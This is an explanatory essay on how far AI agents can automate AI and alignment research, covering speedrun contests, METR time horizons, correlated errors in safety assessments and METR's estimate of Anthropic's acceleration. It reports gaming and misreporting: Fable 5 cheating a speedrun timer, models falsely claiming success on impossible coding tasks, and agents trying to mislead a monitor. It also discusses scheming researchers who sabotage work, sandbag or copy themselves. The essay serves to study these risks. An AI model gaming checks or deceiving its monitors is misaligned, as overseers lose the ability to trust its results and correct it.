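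They also went back to old results, because an idea that did nothing under one recipe can help after the recipe changes, and one that helped can become useless. Opus 5 reopened a setting it had already tuned and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but worked together. One late retest saved it 31 steps. The shadow-evaluation agents lacked these habits. However, an agent on the speedrun gets a number after every run, while a researcher with an open question has to work out what to measure.

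Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of roughly 100 runs the agent also measured it. In 42, the agent discovered without being told that results vary a little even from the same random starting point, because GPUs are not perfectly predictable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between different starting points, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from the same starting point and detect differences that would otherwise need many more runs.

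Fable 5 could therefore account for noise well enough to find real improvements in the speedrun, but in Epoch AI's test it exploited noise by seeking lucky scores. The rules probably explain much of the difference. To claim a record in the speedrun, an agent had to train its recipe from eight fixed starting points and beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect adopted these rules because models in earlier runs abused looser ones.

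### New ideas, and new ways to cheat

None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised the company, since the models clearly understood what they were working on. It could not tell whether the cause was the contest or the models. If anything, cutting off internet access had made the models slightly more creative.

Fable 5 came closer to a new idea in another speedrun, which involves training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. The record was 1.98 seconds on a single GPU. Fable 5's best run cut this by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by starting with shrunken images and moving to full size later, which made the early training steps much faster. The trick was well known from contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in this one. Fable 5 found it in four of its five runs.

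Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. Both thought of shrinking the pictures but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the idea, then wrongly recalled that an existing solution already used it. The newer model did better partly because it tested an idea the others had also had.

Much human research also applies a known technique in a new setting, so Fable 5's result counts as modestly original, though much less so than inventing the technique. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents have plausible ideas on the first day but don't come up with better ones after those fail.

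Fable 5 also cheated more persistently and more cleverly than the older models. It moved work to before the timer started, resubmitted its program to try to get a faster machine, and made the program sleep for a minute so that the GPU could cool down. The contest's timer showed a 22% improvement on the record, but the improvement was 7.6% after people went through the solution and removed the tricks. The worst cheating tended to start after Fable 5 considered the real work finished and received an automatic message to keep going. An agent that is better at research is also better at finding gaps in the rules, so the effort needed to check its work may not fall as quickly as its abilities rise.

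### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast agents are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current estimates. To calculate one, METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

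chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works unaided, and it may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. In recent years the horizon has doubled about every four months, which makes it about eight times as long after a year.

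That pace has made the horizon hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks. Harder tasks are expensive to add because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat problems such as cheating. When a model games the scoring, counting the run as a success lengthens the model's horizon, and counting it as a failure shortens it.

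The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

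Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can do are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend on longer tasks is a better guide to future progress than the earlier trend on shorter ones.

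A larger dispute is whether the horizon applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted a general capabilities score into a horizon, so the estimates are not METR's measurements, and the tasks researchers give agents at work differ from test tasks in many ways. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or 20 months of progress. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem for forecasts based on the trend.

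### METR's November 2026 update

METR has responded by broadening its tests. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgement.

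In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The agents' failure to design useful evaluations matters for alignment research, where Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to be the scarce skill. If agents can't do it, people will have to keep doing it for them, and agents will succeed only on problems that people have already made measurable. The complete lack of useful designs suggests a large gap in the agents' ability, although METR's staff are demanding judges and most new benchmarks may not meet their standard of "useful" either.

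### Newer models on everyday research work

Most of these tests used models that are no longer the best available. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, after the shadow evaluations, Epoch AI's invention test and both speedruns. There is some evidence on how they and their immediate predecessors handle less clearly defined work.

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's own tasks, including planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on the staff's grading rubric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two November models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

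OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents are still uneven at engineering. They complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Agents that can't finish a project alone may still speed up the people who direct them. METR tried to measure this speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

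At least one weakness, the failure to learn from experience, may already be shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with an Epoch AI experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times, keeping notes on what they had learned, and never improved. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models have since become the first to improve substantially over ten games. A board game gives clearer feedback than a research project, so this does not show that these models would abandon a failing paper and start again. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more research questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors.

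## Alignment questions that have no reliable score

Before a company releases a powerful new model, people have to define the model's intended aims precisely enough to recognise a violation, design tests that would expose a model with other aims, and judge from all the results how likely the model is to do serious harm. No program can reliably score this work, and experienced researchers often disagree about whether a colleague has done it well. In the scored experiments, people had defined the aim and built the tests before the agents started, and nobody had to decide whether the resulting models were safe to release.

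### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the alignment work that AI might take over into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has chosen their topic. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes one particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

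The same people usually design measurements and run the experiments that use them, and the design is often the harder part. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless counts the design as conceptual work, because general AI progress could easily automate the rest of empirical research and leave measurement design to people. The evidence so far fits this view. Agents improved the scores on all ten of the failures that Chen and colleagues gave them, while METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations that models designed were useful.

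Conceptual work is hard to automate because an agent gets no clear signal of progress. Africa holds that AI can help brainstorm ways to make a vague concern precise, but people still have to judge whether each version captures it. For example, a researcher might define an honest model as one that never states what it believes to be false. That is easy to test, but a model could pass and still mislead people by leaving things out. Africa concludes that the field should stop paying for more capacity to run experiments and instead invest in researchers with good judgement.

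Developers might also become better at aligning a system than at measuring how aligned it is. Suppose a team has good reason to think a dataset teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour, but the dataset improves the model's audit score. An agent told to maximise the score would keep the dataset. Cotton-Barratt warns that in such cases, optimising the best available metric could produce a worse model than following the team's best guess.

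Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would nearly solve the whole problem, because the same AI could work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust the results. Direct work alone might also produce safe systems, but people would struggle to be confident that the systems were safe, and would have to wonder with each new generation whether the old methods still worked.

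### How honest agents could produce a false safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues give the most detailed argument that automating this work could go badly wrong. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study the next. The agents and their human colleagues write an overall safety assessment, in which they estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

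The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests, to judge whether a very capable model would cause a catastrophe if it could.
2. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so human feedback will teach agents some of the same flaws. Individual studies will then contain errors that neither the agents nor their reviewers notice.
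3. Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, someone has to combine them. Studies that share assumptions can be wrong together, and an assessment that ignores this will be overconfident.
4. Other sciences correct such errors by trying again. In alignment, people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous model, so the agents have to get this work right the first time.

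The history of physics illustrates both the second step and the usual remedy. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The mistake caused no disaster in the meantime because nobody's safety depended on the aether.

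The fourth step does not yet fully apply. Companies can still learn from misbehaviour in deployed models because those models can rarely do irreversible harm, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The argument is about a later period, when a model could do such harm and people have tested their methods only on weaker ones.

A company could also protect itself by trusting AI research less. If it counted a thousand AI-written studies as ten human ones, it might avoid false confidence, but it would lose most of the benefit of automation. It would still have to work out how much to discount the AI studies, while under commercial pressure to discount them only a little.

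### Why reviewers might miss an agent's mistakes

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect more of them in research by agents.

The first is the optimisation pressure mentioned earlier. Training an AI on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but much less thoroughly.

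Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because a person wouldn't make them. An agent building a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but models can pick up on much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so an agent could reveal a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

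The third reason is that aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow. An agent might use unfamiliar concepts, or rely on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then have to accept or reject the conclusion without understanding the argument for it.

Finally, agents that are copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so one copy is less likely to notice what the others missed than one human researcher in a group whose members have had different teachers and careers.

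Bowkis and colleagues add volume as a fifth reason in their paper's introduction. Agents can write far more than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence can hide more complicated connections between its parts.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught these cases, so the tests don't show that reviewers miss such errors. The reviewers of the two rejected agent papers also found serious flaws, though they had already spent months on the same questions. The best evidence that agents make unfamiliar mistakes is that none of the researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment predicted how their agents would cheat. Arguments that people can't follow are still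 hypothetical, since Wen and colleagues could understand the methods their agents found.

Delegating only the scored work does not entirely avoid the problem. An agent that red-teams a model still chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up a scenario and which results to report. Most of these choices probably matter little, but reviewers can't tell in advance which ones will be important. People devised PGR, which agents then tried to raise. If agents start to design the metrics too, the risk grows, because a flawed metric would affect every study that optimises for it.

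### When the evidence fails all at once

Suppose a company has five lines of evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly indicating that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about a dangerous model is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

All five lines of evidence might share a flaw. For example, they might all come from artificial conversations, which some dangerous models recognise as tests. If the flaw makes all five wrong in 5% of cases, they fail together about 5,000 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each line could still be wrong only 10% of the time, with half of its errors coming from the shared flaw, so measuring each one's reliability separately would not reveal the problem.

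Suppose the company starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. After five passes, a company that assumes the studies' errors are independent will put the risk at about one in 100,000, when it is really about one in 21. Passing five more studies with the same flaw would lower the calculated risk to one in ten billion and leave the real risk almost unchanged.

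The 5% is invented, but AI judges do make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

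*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that correlations between pairs of models understate how often all of them fail at once, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, there were almost none that every model got wrong, perhaps because some model usually picks the right option by luck. The open-ended result is more relevant to research, where questions don't come with a list of options.

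An obvious remedy is to have a model from another company do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

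chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between errors of models from the same family, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. At that correlation, both checkers would accept 4.2%. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each checker's error rate from 10% to 7% gives 2.8%, so in this range, making the checkers more accurate reduces shared errors more than making them more different.

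The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. By that method, the rate of joint acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. By another method, the rate was lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. However, a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check misses the error. The method therefore reveals less as models get better at avoiding contradictions.

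These problems might grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. But more accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the number of errors they share could still fall. All of these studies used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured how often agents share errors in alignment research.

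A company could try to base its assessment on a few decisive experiments, so that it has fewer connections between pieces of evidence to track. But if agents choose the experiments, people have to trust that choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from safety engineers, who already draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, although such a network can only include the connections that somebody has noticed.

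### Checking the work and checking how it was produced

Carlsmith takes these difficulties seriously but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts. People would then have to judge work at a level they already know, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's work.

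People can judge a piece of research by examining the work itself or how it was produced. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist could read it, and anyone else could ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements use both methods. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one like it, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Likewise, reviewers of human research usually have good reason to believe that the author was trying to get the right answer, and they may have less reason to believe this of an AI agent.

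AI can help people check the work itself. It can break a large question into smaller ones, or two AI systems can argue opposite sides while a person judges. Carlsmith doubts that such techniques can make up for every gap in expertise. A large team of ordinary crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however well AI divided the task.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how far results from one deliberately misaligned model apply to another. The answers are also hard to combine. A debate can test a chain of deductions by examining its weakest step, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities whose errors are correlated.

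Researchers can use interpretability tools to look for signs of deception or carelessness in how the work was produced. They can also study how training generalises. For example, they could train an agent on the easiest physics problems and test it on harder ones. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on still harder problems that they can't mark.

It is hard to find an easier task that teaches an agent what it needs for the real one. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may become excellent at this, but if those tests miss an important kind of dishonesty, the experiments it designs may miss it too. The developers could find out whether the training worked by judging the new experiments, but they used the easier task because they couldn't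 judge such experiments.

Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can evaluate. Once agents can do experimental alignment research well, companies can have them run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate the rest. For example, companies could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results. They could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

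This is a sensible order of work, and it doesn't require agents to be good at conceptual research from the start. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a human-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But the plan assumes that methods that work when the answers are known will also work when they aren't, and results so far give only moderate support for this. The deception fix in Chen and colleagues' study did much worse on an independent audit than on benchmarks, even though both were measurable.

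### If the AI researcher is itself misaligned

A scheming agent would be much harder to guard against than an honest but fallible one. It could sabotage its research with errors chosen to survive review, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). It might also try to manipulate its supervisors or copy itself to computers they don't control.

Reviewers would need higher standards if the agent doing the research were scheming. A review process that catches an employee's honest bugs may not catch bugs the employee deliberately hid. Scientific review has a good record in physics and biology, but it has rarely faced widespread sabotage. Tests of generalisation would also lose most of their value, because a scheming agent could behave well on every task it knew people could check.

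Success in other fields would also be less reassuring if an agent might be scheming. When an honest agent does excellent work in biology, people have some reason to expect good alignment research from it, but a scheming agent might do the biology as well as it can and sabotage only the research that threatens its plans.

Carlsmith describes three ways to proceed safely. The first AI systems good enough at alignment research may not scheme. If they would, researchers may be able to detect and prevent it. Failing that, people could try to get useful research out of a scheming system by containing it and checking everything it produces. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until people had learned how to rule out scheming. It would suit experiments much better than conceptual work, because people would have to rely almost entirely on checking the output, and conceptual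 work is harder to check.

In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models of the time were scheming. Chen and colleagues' agents did try a few times to mislead their monitor, apparently to get a better score. These attempts show that an agent can try to deceive its supervisors without seeking long-term power.

Hubinger (2025), who works at Anthropic, hopes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that interpretability will help here. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is less clear that it can avoid thinking about the test. Hubinger strongly supports automating alignment research but argues that people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves. They may need to solve some of those problems to make the automated researcher trustworthy. If they have never worked on a problem, they will also struggle to tell an agent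 how well it is doing.

### Could weak-to-strong methods reach unscored work?

Optimists' more direct answer to the lack of scores is Anthropic's idea of using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents for work such as planning research. If human judges were the weak teachers, the model might learn to judge research better than they do.

This only works if the model already knows a lot about what makes research good. METR found that models could not design useful evaluations, which is discouraging, though a model might recognise a good evaluation without being able to produce one.

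The method must also be able to correct the kinds of mistakes the teachers make. EM posterior, which Wen and colleagues tried on a production model, assigns more confidence to a label when teacher and student agree. That is reasonable if they make different mistakes. But a model that has learned from human writing may share a bias with its human judges, and their agreement would then increase the method's confidence in wrong labels.

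Researchers also have to find out whether the training succeeded. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which nobody has for planning research. Researchers would have to test a method on tasks with hidden answers and then trust it on tasks that have no known answers. The evidence doesn't yet justify that trust, because the agents' methods carried over unevenly even to other scored tasks.

Even correct answers may not be enough. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike admitted little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, including some for which Anthropic's team had labels. The team's best guess was that those tasks don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. A general weak-to-strong method would be extremely valuable, and agents are a cheap way to look for one, but researchers can still only hope that one exists.

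Leike shares Anthropic's hope that volume can make up for poor taste, and adds that agents could replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication guards well against lucky results, but it doesn't fix a badly designed experiment, which will produce the same misleading result every time.

Leike's strongest point is that people only need a trustworthy AI that is as good at alignment research as they are, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. He argues that they will be able to understand its work because alignment research is their own field. This largely answers the worry about incomprehensible arguments, at least while agents remain near human level. It helps less with the volume of work, since researchers can't read ten thousand papers even if they could understand any one of them.

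### When people keep the conceptual work

Agents would be very useful even if they never learned to do conceptual research. People could decide what to study and what the results mean, and leave nearly everything in between to agents.

How much agents help depends on how long people spend checking their results. If people still make the conceptual decisions, and those are a tenth of the work, output can grow at most tenfold, as in Leike's arithmetic for Superalignment. If people also spend 15% of their old workload checking the agents' results, the limit falls to fourfold. Both percentages are hypothetical, but the example shows why better ways of checking could matter as much as better agents.

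Even a fourfold increase would be a big gain for a field with few researchers, so this reply is stronger than the one about weak-to-strong supervision. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to become good at empirical research as a by-product of general AI progress, so alignment researchers could do more good by preparing better metrics for those agents to work on than by hurrying that progress along. But capabilities research may speed up by more than fourfold, and human judgement would then fall behind.

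### Will alignment research be automated later than capabilities research?

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues, a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that automated alignment research may lag behind automated capabilities research. The argument depends on whether researchers can get feedback that is both direct and safe. Suppose a company wants to train an AI to make money. It could reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money, but the company can try again after losing some.

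Capabilities research has similar feedback. It may be hard to tell in advance whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves a benchmark or earns revenue. Capabilities research can still produce a dangerous system, but an agent can find out whether its idea worked without causing a disaster. The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence and see what happens, which could be disastrous if the method failed. Researchers could use approval from human experts as a safer signal, but agents might then learn to produce work that merely looks good.

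One argument against a lag is that alignment and capabilities research both involve training models, running experiments and interpreting noisy results, so agents that can do one can do much of the other. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power. Capabilities researchers also have to choose between vague ideas, and their agents cheat too. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to learn how to judge work that has no simple score, both for their own research and to sell AI that can do biology or business strategy. Alignment researchers could use what they learn.

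That help might arrive too late. A company in a hurry might automate capabilities research first and leave biology for later. It might also train its AI on scored tasks until the AI became good at unscored ones too, and by then the AI might be capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger. Mistakes in safety research can also do more harm than mistakes in capabilities research, because a flawed safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous model, while a flawed capabilities idea may just waste a training run.

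A lag looks likely for conceptual research and overall safety judgements, but not for most experimental work. Statistics about how much alignment research AI does can obscure this difference, because agents could run 95% of the experiments while people still did nearly all the work of interpreting the results.

How much a lag matters depends on its length and on the pace of AI progress. Alignment research has to solve the problems of each level of capability before that level arrives but, as the UK note points out, it doesn't have to advance at the same rate as capabilities research. A one-year lag would be harmless if the next dangerous level were five years away, or if companies were willing to wait.

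Much also depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can correct their methods as they go. A reader who replied to the note was hopeful for this reason, and said that AI progress had been rapid but continuous and that the gaps between releases were shrinking. Hubinger is less reassured, because the misaligned behaviour researchers have found so far has been easy to recognise, and methods that work on it may not work on a model that is good at hiding its misalignment.

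### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

To study how well people judge research, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and their judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, or research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have seen the results.

Several of their proposals test the agents. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a completed project, then compare how well it and a human continue. Kirgis and colleagues' test with two unpublished papers was similar, but it gave agents only the central question. Researchers could also ask agents to forecast sets of connected events and then check the outcomes. An agent that treated the events as independent would too often misjudge how many happen together. This tests fairly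 directly whether agents can combine correlated evidence, and it doesn't depend on human opinions about what good research looks like.

Other proposed experiments test the people who supervise agents. Non-experts could use AI help to try to solve research problems that experts have already solved, with different team structures and review methods. If they came close to the experts' results, Carlsmith's hopes for AI-assisted checking would look much more realistic. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

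*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a simpler version, in which safety researchers review AI output without knowing that it contains planted flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something like it might. The result would be more informative if reviewers missed the flaws than if they caught them, because experimenters can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and part of the worry is errors that would not occur to a person.

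One last proposal would give reviewers far less to read and fewer connections to keep track of. An agent would study a large body of research and replace it with a few new studies designed to preserve as much of its information as possible. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Developers could score those predictions automatically and train on the score. But the score would measure only how faithfully the new studies reproduced the old conclusions, so an error that ran through the original research would carry over into the new studies.

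## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The faster capabilities research goes, the less time people have for the alignment work that agents can't yet do. The best outside evidence on its pace is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Readers can partly check the measured speedup, but its cause is a judgement by METR that they mostly can't check.

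### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to try them.

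Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

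In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress could appeal to investors and would also support Amodei's warnings. By contrast, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it was probably not looking for evidence to confirm one.

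### Two slopes on one graph

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index combines many benchmarks, it can compare a new model with one from two years ago, even though the old model's tests are now too easy to be useful. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope of the trend before and after October 2025:

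acceleration = (AECI points gained per year since October 2025) / (AECI points gained per year before)

The earlier period starts in March 2024. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access, which puts them on the same timeline as released models.

METR's main estimate of the ratio of the recent trend to the earlier one is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If the ratio is 1.9, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, and Anthropic has made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace.

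The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. METR's staff allow for this in their overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

| Way of analysing the scores | New slope as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
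| METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Estimate before the latest internal models, as Mowshowitz reports it | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph to see how well other explanations fit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, scored far above its predecessors. If that was a one-off jump, a single straight line through all the later models mistakes part of it for a faster trend. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay agrees, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits well. On that view, the pace may have reached double only recently, after running at around 1.5 times for much of 2026.

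The distinction matters because a company can't repeat a one-off gain every few months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it belonged to a new tier of larger models, and that progress could slow again once training compute returned to its trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against this explanation for the trend as a whole, but it may not rule out a one-off jump from an unusually large model.

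### Why the figure falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. One of METR's two explanations is that the scores for Anthropic's older models were too low. Part of the apparent speedup would then reflect abilities those models already had, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth.

The other possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then overstate what their models can do, and including them could hide some of Anthropic's real progress. In that case, 1.9 would be the better estimate.

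*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks than for those Epoch AI uses, which would inflate AECI. Scores on new, private tasks that no developer had seen would help settle the question. The existing benchmarks will become less useful as models approach perfect scores, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

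Some acceleration seems likely, since nearly all these analyses find a factor of at least 1.4. But the public data alone don't support "twice as fast" much better than "one and a half times as fast".

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The guess isn't based on the slope of the AECI, which would look the same if Anthropic had hired better researchers instead.

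By METR's best guesses, progress is twice as fast as before, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the rate has actually risen only to 1.4, the same 80% share means AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

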